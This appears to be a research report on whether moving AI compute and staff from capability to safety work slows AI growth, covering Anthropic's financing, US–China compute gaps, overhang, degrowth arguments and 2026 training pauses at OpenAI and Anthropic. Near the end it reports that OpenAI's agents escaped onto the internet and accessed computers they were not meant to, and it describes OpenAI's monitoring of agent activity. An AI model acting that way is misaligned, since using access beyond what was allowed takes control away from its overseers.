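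Anthropic could still pay for its existing commitments for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sale and a private placement raised another $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal. Together these would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, even without any revenue. Weak revenue would therefore affect new contracts long before it affected existing ones. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of planned purchases without fixed dollar commitments, and these purchases might be among the easiest to reduce.

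Lower revenue would also make borrowing more expensive. A March 2026 deal lets Anthropic pay some of its equipment leases by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chipmaker Broadcom. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* reports that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, rising to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. The higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors were already worried that AI companies might never earn back their infrastructure spending.

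If a company stopped paying for its chips, others could still use them. In October, Anthropic arranged a $63 billion deal in which a new company buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that the equipment serves as collateral, so lenders could sell it to someone else if the payments stopped. Broadcom would then make up any difference between the sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt. If Anthropic owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

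How quickly a new user could start using the chips depends on their type. The deal covers the specialised chips that Broadcom makes with Google. An analyst quoted by UA.News considers these harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's, because fewer customers have software and staff suited to them. Some could sit idle for a time, which would reduce the compute in use but not the number of chips.

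### Does money for safety displace other research?

When a government or foundation pays for extra safety research, its money may take chips or people away from other work. Economists call this crowding out.

The amount depends on how supply and demand respond to price. When safety researchers rent more chips, the price rises slightly. Let σ be the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent, and let η be the percentage by which other users cut back. For a small purchase, the fraction of the chips that comes from other users is

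η / (η + σ).

Suppose η is 0.9. Over a few months, chipmakers and data centres can add little capacity, so σ might be 0.1, and 90 percent of the safety researchers' chips would come from other users. Over several years, σ might be 2.1, and only 30 percent would. These values are illustrative, but because supply can expand more over time, money for safety compute mostly shifts existing chips between users at first and mostly pays for new ones later.

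The market in 2026 looked like the short-run case. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, most likely because Anthropic and OpenAI were buying so much compute. Large developers have long contracts, so a price rise mainly hurts those who rent at short notice, such as university researchers and small companies. A foundation that rents chips for safety research is therefore more likely to displace a start-up than to slow capability research at OpenAI.

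Researchers are harder to add than chips because they take years to train. Suppose 1,000 qualified safety researchers earn $500,000 each, and funders increase the total payroll by 20 percent, from $500 million to $600 million. If the higher pay attracts only 50 more researchers, their number grows by 5 percent and the average salary rises to about $571,000.

Most people who can quickly become safety researchers already work on AI. If the 50 recruits come from capability teams, the money slows capability research too. The slowdown may be small, because companies can pay a great deal to keep the people they want most. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion.

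### Who else has the chips

A company's decision to buy fewer chips has less effect on the world total if the company has a small share of the world's chips. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but not all were in use yet. About 16 million were in use if chips take three months to install, and about 12 million if they take six. OpenAI's 1.7 million are 11 percent of 16 million and 14 percent of 12 million, so Epoch AI puts its share at 10 to 15 percent.

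| Users of AI compute, end of 2025 | Estimated share of the world's working AI chips |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| Those three plus the frontier AI teams at Google and Meta | Probably under 50% |

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips, but it rented many to other companies and used some for products such as recommendation systems. The chips outside the five leading developers also supported smaller companies' language models, image generators, and research in biology and robotics.

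If Anthropic had given up a tenth of its chips at the end of 2025, it would have released the equivalent of about 119,000 H100s. Other users could have absorbed these easily, since they made up 0.7 percent of the 16 million in use. xAI made a much larger transfer in 2026, when it rented Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. The deal let Anthropic use a competitor's chips without changing the total amount of installed compute.

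While chips are scarce, one buyer purchasing fewer of them hardly affects the world's installed compute. If the buyer cancels an order, the next customer gets those chips sooner, an effect called leakage. The total falls only if so many buyers cut back that chipmakers reduce production or postpone new factories.

That could change within a few years. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20 percent of world compute, and grow at OpenAI's rate while the world grows at its own, have 40 percent after about two and a half years and around 80 percent after five. Few other buyers could then take over their cancelled orders, so if the two companies bought less, world compute would grow more slowly.

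Once the leading developers had most of the chips, their growth would probably slow even without any move towards safety. Companies were already investing in AI chips and data centres at a rate approaching $1 trillion a year. To keep up the leading developers' fourfold growth, total investment would then have to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy. A later slowdown in chip purchases would therefore be weak evidence that safety spending had caused it.

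### Do less cautious companies pull ahead?

When one developer slows down, the date of the world's best model moves only as far as its lead allows. If the developer delays its own progress by *d* months and is *L* months ahead of the next company, the frontier moves back by

the smaller of *d* and *L*.

Suppose a company with a two-month lead halves its research compute and falls 4.1 months behind its own schedule. The best model in the world then arrives two months late, and a rival releases it. If the company had no lead, the best model would not be delayed. The main argument against acting alone is that careful developers fall behind and less careful ones decide what happens next. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic accepts this argument. It won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and it tells investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its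 own research.

National laws have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a limit in one country helps companies elsewhere. A very strict limit could also lead companies to try to move abroad.

The formula assumes that the follower's progress doesn't depend on the leader's, but Chinese developers' progress clearly does. ChinaTalk calls their strategy "drafting", after cyclists who ride behind others to save effort. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation), use methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy training tasks and data more cheaply once these are a few months old. If the leader slows down, they have less to copy.

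ChinaTalk's estimate of this dependence comes partly from IFP. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, and the remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch AI observes between American and Chinese public releases. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally for some time before releasing them.

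These numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much lead a shift in compute would cost. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The next table assumes that both countries' companies start with half of their compute in capability research, that only the American ones cut it, and that the gap has had time to settle. It shows two possibilities, since drafting could recover half of whatever lead exists or up to 6.5 months of it:

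| Research share at American companies | Compute advantage in research | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers up to 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 25% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 15% | 4.8 times | 7.4 months | 3.7 months | 0.9 months |
| 5% | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months | None |

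The table fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under restrictions on compute, but probably not all of it. The remaining lead is much smaller at a share of 5 percent, which the AI Futures Project proposed in August, than at 15 percent.

Drafting may also become harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic has early evidence that its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Hiding the reasoning helps less in programming, the skill most useful for automating AI research, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses.

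A second policy ChinaTalk considers would let companies keep building but make them hold new models back for safety tests. If drafting saves Chinese developers six months and American companies release their models six months later, the delay sets Chinese developers back by about as much as it sets back American releases, so the true gap could stay the same or grow. Customers would wait longer for better services, but capability research inside the companies would continue at full speed, so this kind of delay is not pacing.

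### How large is the American advantage?

Forethought's case for American restraint relies more on the US lead in chips than on drafting. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models. Since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87, this implies a research elasticity of about one half, the value Gan assumes.

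On these figures, an American company could match its counterpart's research speed with about 29 percent of the compute it now uses for research. A company that uses 50 percent of its compute for research could cut that share to about 14 percent, close to the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose, and use the rest of its compute for safety and customers.

Matching the counterpart's speed is not enough to keep a lead, however, if the counterpart can also copy. A 15 percent cap leaves American companies with plenty of extra research compute if their advantage is 16 to 1, but with almost none if it is 3.5 to 1, in which case copying could close the gap. Whether the cap appears to threaten the American lead therefore depends on whether we compare groups of companies or single companies.

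The choice depends partly on whether China would pool its chips, an objection Parrack addresses. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, China has at most a tenth of the world's total, about as much as OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. A single Chinese project with all of the country's chips would therefore have roughly as much compute as the largest American developer, unless American companies pooled their chips too.

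Parrack also argues that an American slowdown in research would leave more compute for running AI in the economy and, if necessary, the military. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China puts half a unit into research. If the United States matches that half unit, it has 8.5 left for other uses and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If three American companies each had to match a pooled Chinese project, they would need 1.5 units, and the ratio would fall to 15 to 1. AI services could therefore grow faster in the United States under pacing, even if its lead in capability shrank.

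Another part of the argument doesn't depend on ratios. A lead is worth little if another country can steal the models, and Parrack thinks American companies are not on track to protect theirs from a foreign government. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security. Slowing down might not even delay them overall if it prevented accidents like the ones that interrupted OpenAI's work in 2026.

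### What ordinary safety rules cost

Many warnings about China concern much smaller measures than a cap on research. Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the safety laws under discussion in the United States would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model. These laws require companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find.

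He starts with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, and estimates their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent to that cost. People at AI companies told him that delay, complexity and staff matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested using 1 percent instead. He adds up to another 1 percent for possible later rules, such as requiring independent audits and chips that report their location.

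If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's, a 2 percent increase in costs would reduce that to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years. On that scale, the loss is between three and six days:

log<sub>10</sub>(1.02) × 365 days ≈ 3 days, or × 730 days ≈ 6 days.

The estimate is informal, and he says it could be ten times too low. It also provides little evidence about the effect of moving compute to safety research on the scale of the pacing proposals. A company that moves ten percentage points out of 50 loses 20 percent of its research compute, which sets it back one to two months by the same measure.

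Decisions about chip exports could matter far more than either. Astral Codex Ten cites IFP projections that allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China would shrink the American advantage in new compute from 10–30 times to about two times. A drop from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. If the government slowed its own companies while allowing these sales, both policies would reduce the lead, but the sales would account for most of the loss.

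### When postponed progress comes back

Even a slowdown that every company joined might not last. Opponents of pacing argue that it builds up an overhang, making progress slower for a while and then dangerously fast. AI Impacts, a research group, studied this when GPT-4 was new. It finds that the fast progress happens only if the limit on training ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and they are also able to catch up to where they would have been.

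The second condition depends on how progress works. In one simple model, a company held back for a year and then released jumps straight to the level it would have reached anyway. In another, it resumes at its old rate and stays a year behind for good. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where. One hypothetical test is how good a model would have been if someone had trained it with GPT-4's compute in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was what mattered and catching up is easy. If it would have been much worse, developers needed the intervening years to learn how to use that much compute.

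Gan's equation also gives a result between the two extremes. Suppose a law limits capability research to 15 percent of a company's compute for the first year of the takeoff and then expires, and the company goes back to 50 percent. When the law expires, the company is 4.4 months behind. Its compute for capability research immediately more than triples, and its pace rises by about 83 percent. By the end of the takeoff, the delay has shrunk by about 40 percent, to 2.6 months, mostly because the company does the postponed work with more chips than it would have had earlier.

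Catching up is harder than the equation implies. Developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. Better models also bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and data, and they help with research, so a company that spent a year with weaker models would have less of all of these. AI Impacts concludes that these feedback loops make a full return to the old path less realistic.

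What the company did with its compute in the meantime matters as well:

| Where the compute went | How quickly capability research could get it back |
|---|---|
| Safety research in the same company | Almost at once, if the chips suit the work |
| The company's own customers | Quickly, but the company would lose sales |
| Another company | Only when the rental contract ends |
| Nowhere, because the company bought fewer chips | Only after ordering and installing new ones |

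Overhang is therefore largest when installed compute grows the most. If pacing doesn't affect chip purchases, developers can use the chips for capability research as soon as the limit ends. If purchases fall, installed compute grows more slowly, and developers are less able to catch up. An advocate of pacing can't claim both that it leaves investment unchanged and that the delay is sure to last.

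The other condition, a sudden end to the limit, depends on politics. Legislators might let the law expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it in alarm after a foreign rival announced a breakthrough. Leakage abroad therefore makes an overhang more dangerous, because a rival that catches up gives the government a reason to lift every restriction when companies have the most unused compute.

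Lawmakers can reduce the danger by deciding in advance how the limit will end. AI Impacts suggests raising the ceiling gradually or replacing it with audits and safety tests of large training runs. Under Gan's assumptions, raising the research share from 15 to 50 percent in equal steps over a year would spread out the 83 percent increase in pace. It would also leave more time for safety work when models are most capable, which is when AI Impacts considers that time most valuable.

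Some ways of slowing AI create little or no overhang. If a tax makes chips more expensive, companies buy fewer and have no idle stock to redirect later. Nor can developers who share fewer research ideas recover the lost discoveries just by training a larger model. Both measures reduce growth more permanently than a cap on research share, whether or not any of the money or compute goes to safety.

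## What do degrowth writers say about moving resources between sectors?

Degrowth writers argue that expanding a cleaner industry does little for the environment unless the dirtier one shrinks. They write about whole economies, but an AI company can run into the same problem if it gives safety research a larger share of its compute while every use of compute keeps growing. In this section, growth means an increase in the total energy, materials or compute in use, except at the end, which compares how different rules affect the pace of capability gains.

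### A planned reduction

In *What does degrowth mean* (2021), the economic anthropologist Jason Hickel defines degrowth as a planned reduction of energy and resource use that would also lower inequality and improve people's lives. He wants it only for high-income countries, since many poor countries need to use more energy and materials. In *Post-growth* (2025), Kallis, Hickel and colleagues add that the change should be democratic.

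Degrowth writers want to reduce throughput, the energy and materials that pass through an economy. They don't aim to reduce gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, but Hickel expects it to grow more slowly or fall as a result. He wants governments to prepare for this with a shorter working week, a job guarantee and retraining. That is his main answer to people who equate degrowth with a recession, in which output falls without a plan and many people lose their jobs. Parrique (2025), in *Defining degrowth*, lists several critics who make this kind of mistake, including one who calls degrowth a "centrally planned recession".

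A recession also hits useful and harmful industries alike. Hickel would instead cut the production of SUVs, weapons, beef and advertising while expanding healthcare and education. Degrowth therefore involves moving a lot of resources between sectors, but its supporters reject the idea that this is enough.

### Why the total may not fall

The fullest version of this criticism is about services. *Decoupling debunked* (Parrique, Barth and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to doubt some economists' hope that rich countries can keep growing without using more resources if they produce fewer goods and more services, such as education or insurance.

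Services also use resources. A university needs buildings, heating and computers, and its students have to travel there. Parrique and colleagues cite a calculation that every dollar spent on services in the United States in 2004 required 25 cents of output from manufacturing, utilities and transport.

People who work in services also spend their wages on goods. Kallis and colleagues report a global study in which all sectors had roughly equal effects on climate, land and water, partly for this reason. But this spending is a reason against moving workers into services only if the move raises total income. A factory worker who becomes a teacher at the same salary will probably buy about as much as before.

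The most important reason is that new services usually add to the production of goods without replacing it. Suppose a country produces 100 units of goods, each of which takes 3 units of energy, and 100 units of services, each of which takes 1. Then its service sector doubles:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 100 | 100 |
| Services | 100 | 200 |
| Services' share of output | 50% | 67% |
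| Energy per unit of output | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Total energy | 400 | 500 |

The economy looks cleaner by two measures but uses 25 percent more energy. If each extra unit of services also requires a quarter of a unit of goods, total energy rises to 575.

Some services, such as advertising, exist to sell more goods. A country can also appear to use fewer resources because its factories have moved abroad. Parrique and colleagues favour moving jobs out of the most damaging sectors, but conclude that governments should cut those sectors' output directly because they can't count on services to replace it.

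### What happened as services grew

Fix (2019), in *Dematerialization Through Services*, tested whether countries with larger service sectors use less fossil fuel and emit less carbon dioxide. He used World Bank data on 217 countries from 1991 to 2017 and estimated the exponent α in

emissions per person ∝ (services' share of jobs)<sup>α</sup>.

A negative α would mean that emissions fall as the service sector grows. Fix found an α of 2.21 when comparing countries. If services provide 55 percent of jobs in one country and 50 percent in another, the first typically emits about 23 percent more per person. Within single countries over time, α averaged 0.90, but the data covered too few years for a firm result.

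The comparison between countries mostly shows that rich countries have more service jobs and higher emissions. It can't show what would happen if a country moved workers into services while its income stayed the same. Fix himself thinks service sectors expand as part of economic growth, which also raises energy use. His data are therefore good evidence that growth in services hasn't reduced emissions by itself, but weak evidence about a planned shift that also limits industry.

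The results for emissions per dollar of GDP are less clear. Within countries, emissions per dollar tended to fall as services grew, with an average exponent of −0.87. Fix considers this unimportant because environmental damage depends on total emissions. He borrows a comparison from other researchers: an elephant uses about a sixth as much energy per kilogram as a mouse, but about 50,000 times as much in total.

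A modelling study by Hardt and colleagues comes closer to testing a planned shift. *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (Savin and van den Bergh, 2024) reports its finding that moving activity into five labour-intensive service sectors would reduce total energy use only slightly, because those services depend on energy used elsewhere.

### Green growth and the critics of degrowth

Supporters of green growth think that output can rise while environmental damage falls. Kallis and colleagues, who favour post-growth policies, acknowledge that several rich countries cut their carbon emissions between 2005 and 2015 while their economies grew, even counting the emissions from making their imports. But they say that growth was unusually slow in many of these countries, and that emissions fell too slowly to meet climate targets fairly. To meet them fairly, the United Kingdom would have to cut its emissions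 by 10 percent a year, twice what it has promised. They also report that no country has lastingly reduced its total use of materials while its economy grew.

The difference between carbon and materials probably comes from substitution. A wind farm can do the job of a coal plant, so a country can close the plant and still have electricity. Hickel agrees that renewable energy can separate emissions from GDP, but doubts that countries can build enough of it in time if their economies keep growing at the usual rate. Expanding one activity can therefore reduce another when the new one does the same job and people stop using the old one.

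Savin and van den Bergh criticise the degrowth literature as a whole. They reviewed 561 studies and classified almost 90 percent as opinion. Only 17 used formal models and 54 analysed data. Many of the studies with data relied on about a dozen interviews or on unusual places, such as small Greek islands and an ecovillage of around 30 people. Few studies looked at public support for it, and most of those concluded that degrowth wasn't politically feasible.

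Kallis called the review "a bad-faith hit piece", and Parrique argues in a reply that its method has three main flaws, including its sample selection. The complaint about the sample has some merit, because Savin and van den Bergh included only publications with "degrowth", "postgrowth" or a hyphenated form of either in the title. They mention two relevant modelling studies that this rule left out, and it also excludes Fix's paper and *Decoupling debunked*. The review is thus a serious criticism of degrowth as a programme for government, but it contains little about whether growth in service sectors reduces resource use.

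### Data centres and digital degrowth

Michael Kwet applies degrowth to technology in his book *Digital Degrowth*. In an excerpt published by Truthdig, *The case for digital degrowth*, he calls for a cap on global material use and much less inequality within and between countries. He argues that the technology industry contributes to ecological destruction mainly through the concentration of wealth and unequal trade, rather than through its direct environmental footprint. In Berliner Gazette's *Digital Degrowth and ‘Smart’ Cities*, he adds that American companies dominate the global digital economy. Moving chips from one research team to another inside such a company would not change any of this.

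Other writers focus on the physical growth of computing. A post on the blog Transforming Society questions the assumption that bigger AI models are better. In *Datacenter Degrowth and Decentralization as a Chance for Europe*, Fricke calls for a moratorium on data centres. Luccioni and colleagues report that Ireland and the Netherlands have already halted construction of new ones in certain regions because of the strain on their electricity grids. A regional ban limits the total in that region, but companies can build elsewhere, so it may have little effect on the world's installed compute.

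Electricity is the most useful measure of AI growth for these purposes, because it covers every chip whatever its task. Published figures vary a lot:

- Information and communication technology as a whole, including phones, computers and networks, used 3.9 percent of the world's electricity in 2007 and 4.6 percent in 2012, according to studies that Parrique and colleagues cite. They also cite a forecast of up to 51 percent by 2030.
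- Data centres used about 2 percent, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures that Luccioni and colleagues gave in 2025. The IEA expected this demand to more than double by 2026.
- Another IEA projection, mentioned in Bianet's *Larry Lohmann*, an interview with a critic of AI, is that data centres' electricity use could double by 2030.

The 51 percent figure was the top of a wide range and now looks very unlikely. But all the projections show electricity use rising, and none depends on how companies divide their chips between safety and capability research.

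### Does the criticism apply to safety compute?

Degrowth writers make their case about energy, materials and inequality. Extending it to compute for AI safety is an inference, and some parts of the argument apply better than others.

Moving compute from capability research to safety research saves almost no electricity, because a chip uses about as much running either kind of experiment. Shifting from industry to services at least lowers direct energy use per dollar of output. According to Fix, American service industries use about a third or a quarter as much as American industry does. Someone whose only concern was the environment would therefore have little reason to support moving compute to safety research.

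The argument about wages hardly matters here, because safety researchers spend little of their pay on AI. The argument about advertising applies more closely, since safety work that makes a product more attractive can help a company sell more AI.

Whether safety research replaces capability research or is added to it depends on the time span considered. When a company reassigns a chip to safety research, capability research loses that chip. But if the company's total compute doubles every six months and it cuts capability research from 50 to 40 percent of the total, capability research is back to its earlier amount of compute in about two months. After that, the company is like the country in the table, with a different mix of activities and more of each.

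The comparison with services fails in one respect, because safety research is supposed to make capability research less dangerous, whereas a yoga studio doesn't make a steel mill cleaner. Safety research is more like filters on the mill's chimney, which can be worthwhile even if the mill keeps growing, as long as they keep up with the smoke. The degrowth argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that moving compute will reduce total AI growth, but it doesn't show that the move is useless for safety.

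### Shares and caps

Degrowth writers would limit the total directly. Both the AI Futures Project and Larsen and Dean would instead limit capability research to a share of each company's compute. The next table shows how much this matters in Gan's model of a takeoff, starting from 100 units of compute, 50 of them in capability research. The first row is Gan's full-speed case.

| Rule | Capability research at the start | Capability research in month 18 | Installed compute in month 18 | Takeoff ends in month |
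|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 400 | 800 | 18 |
| Capability research limited to 15% of compute | 15 | 120 | 800 | 25 |
| Capability research limited to 50 units | 50 | 50 | 800 | 32 |
| Installed compute frozen at 100 units, same shares | 50 | 50 | 100 | 32 |
| Installed compute frozen and capability research limited to 15% | 15 | 15 | 100 | 58 |

The 50-unit limit causes about twice the delay of the 15 percent limit because it doesn't loosen as the company buys more chips. This happens even though the 15 percent limit cuts capability research's compute by 70 percent on the first day, when the 50-unit limit cuts none. These results come from a model with several assumed numbers, but the basic contrast holds whenever compute grows quickly.

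The two rules that hold capability research at 50 units have the same effect on the pace of capability gains. If only capability research is limited, the company can still expand its services and safety research, and its electricity use can keep rising. If installed compute is frozen, customers have 45 units in month 18 instead of 360, although better models make up for some of the loss. Degrowth writers might welcome that outcome in rich countries, but most advocates of AI safety have no reason to want it, since limiting only capability research delays dangerous capabilities just as long.

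Freezing the total wouldn't protect safety research either. A company that could no longer buy chips might move chips to capability research from safety work or from customers. If this raised capability research from 50 to 70 units, the takeoff would end in month 27 instead of month 32. A cap on electricity would be looser still, because newer chips do more work with the same power. If their efficiency doubled every two years and the company kept replacing its old chips, the takeoff would end in about month 26. Either cap would need a second rule about how companies use what they have.

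A fixed minimum, by contrast, becomes a smaller share of the total as compute grows, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to alignment did. So while compute is growing, regulators should cap capability research at a fixed amount if they want the limit to last, and set the minimum for safety research as a share of the total if they want it to keep pace.

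## What happened when AI companies shifted resources in 2026?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, held back some models and moved compute or staff into safety work. These changes delayed particular models, which affected the services customers received. There is no sign that they reduced installed compute or spending, and they probably affected the pace of capability gains too little to measure.

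### OpenAI's pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow development of an unreleased model called Astra because internal tests could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its own research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* adds that a "significant number" of jobs were still waiting to meet the higher security standard. But other research and work on customer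 products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after saying it would slow the model's development. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that the pause would affect later releases more than the next ones.

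The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when OpenAI's agents again got onto the internet and accessed computers they weren't meant to. OpenAI's new detection system flagged the activity within 15 minutes. By the end of the month, the company had paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back, and acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

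### Where OpenAI's compute went

The best figure for how much compute moved comes from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. He told MIT Technology Review that the company had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the interview, doesn't make clear whether he meant 5 to 10 percent of all OpenAI's compute or of the compute it uses for training. The difference matters:

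| What the 5 to 10 percent refers to | Share of all compute moved | Loss to capability research | Effect on the pace, with Gan's elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 5–10% | 10–20% | 5–11% slower |
| Research compute only | 2.5–5% | 5–10% | 3–5% slower |

The table assumes that research took half of OpenAI's compute, as it did in 2025. On the first reading, which is closer to the reported wording, the shift would have been equivalent to 85,000 to 170,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A 3 percent share for safety research would have been about 52,000 at that time, so OpenAI would have moved more compute than all of its safety research probably used.

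Most of the shifted resources may have gone to run-time safeguards rather than safety research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. The 20 percent is a share of the inference compute being monitored and varies a lot from job to job, according to an August article on OpenAI's pause in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which OpenAI's strongest models use tools, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity.

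Much of reinforcement learning is inference, so a lot of OpenAI's training compute now needs monitoring. If monitoring takes 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, five percentage points of the company's compute would be enough to monitor 25 points of inference, and ten would be enough for 50. Monitoring alone could more easily account for the lower figure. If Chen's higher figure is right and he meant all compute, OpenAI was probably also giving more compute to other safety work. By November, the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external uses, so monitoring is likely to keep needing compute.

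A pause can free far more compute than safety researchers are ready to use. If the work OpenAI paused in August had occupied 100,000 GPUs, two weeks would have freed about 34 million GPU-hours, roughly 800 times what Google DeepMind needed for the original Gemma Scope. OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and safety evaluations during the pause, but outsiders don't know how it divided the chips between them.

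Investigating the Hugging Face attack took little compute by comparison. Experts told Fortune that the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments in 2026 at $50 billion a year, so this equals about 40 minutes to two and a half hours of spending. The engineering work on new safeguards cost more, but OpenAI described it only as a "great cost".

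### Anthropic's pauses and staff moves

In mid-August, Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause. It argued that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside organisations.

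The larger change came on 30 November, when Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

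Smaller research projects continued. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another during testing. But it had released improved models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, only three weeks earlier.

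The staff moves probably slow capability research even if no chips move, because most of the teams that lost people work directly on making models stronger. How much compute moved with the staff is unknown. If Anthropic gave safety researchers the chips reserved for the delayed run, safety's share of research compute would rise well above the 6 percent the company reported for a week in July, but the share might hardly change if other capability projects used those chips.

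Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That figure is for the release of Anthropic's next model, while Lifland's estimate of only two or three days is for the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The model may well come out six weeks late, but it may also be better than it would have been in November, because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay.

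When Anthropic trains a model that advances its capabilities, it will also try waiting 14 days before using that model to help develop successors. The wait gives researchers time to examine the model first. In Gan's model of the takeoff, a 14-day lag throughout would delay the end by about three weeks, because each new AI model would start contributing later. The real effect could be smaller if Anthropic already spends much of that time on testing. Amodei wants legislation to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

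### What changed before and after

If these shifts had slowed AI growth noticeably, the effect should appear in public figures. The available figures don't line up neatly with the pauses:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | In August, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November |
| OpenAI's quarterly revenue | $5.7 billion in the first quarter | $6.7 billion in the second, before the pauses |
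| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | More than $11.5 billion in the second quarter | About $17 billion in the third |
| Anthropic's compute contracts | At least $518 billion with six partners, in a September draft | $895.4 billion in all, by November |
| Share prices | AI shares fell briefly after calls for a slowdown in autumn | Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share offering |

The contract totals may not cover exactly the same agreements, so the increase between them does not precisely measure new orders. Still, the increase makes it unlikely that the company was cutting back on chips. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, but that was before it announced its six-week delay, and the second quarter's pace would have been hard to sustain anyway.

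OpenAI's revenue was already growing much more slowly than Anthropic's in the second quarter, before OpenAI paused anything. According to investors cited by Yicai, some shareholders were disappointed, and the company's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in the same quarter. Weak revenue growth later in the year would therefore not have been good evidence that pausing hurt sales.

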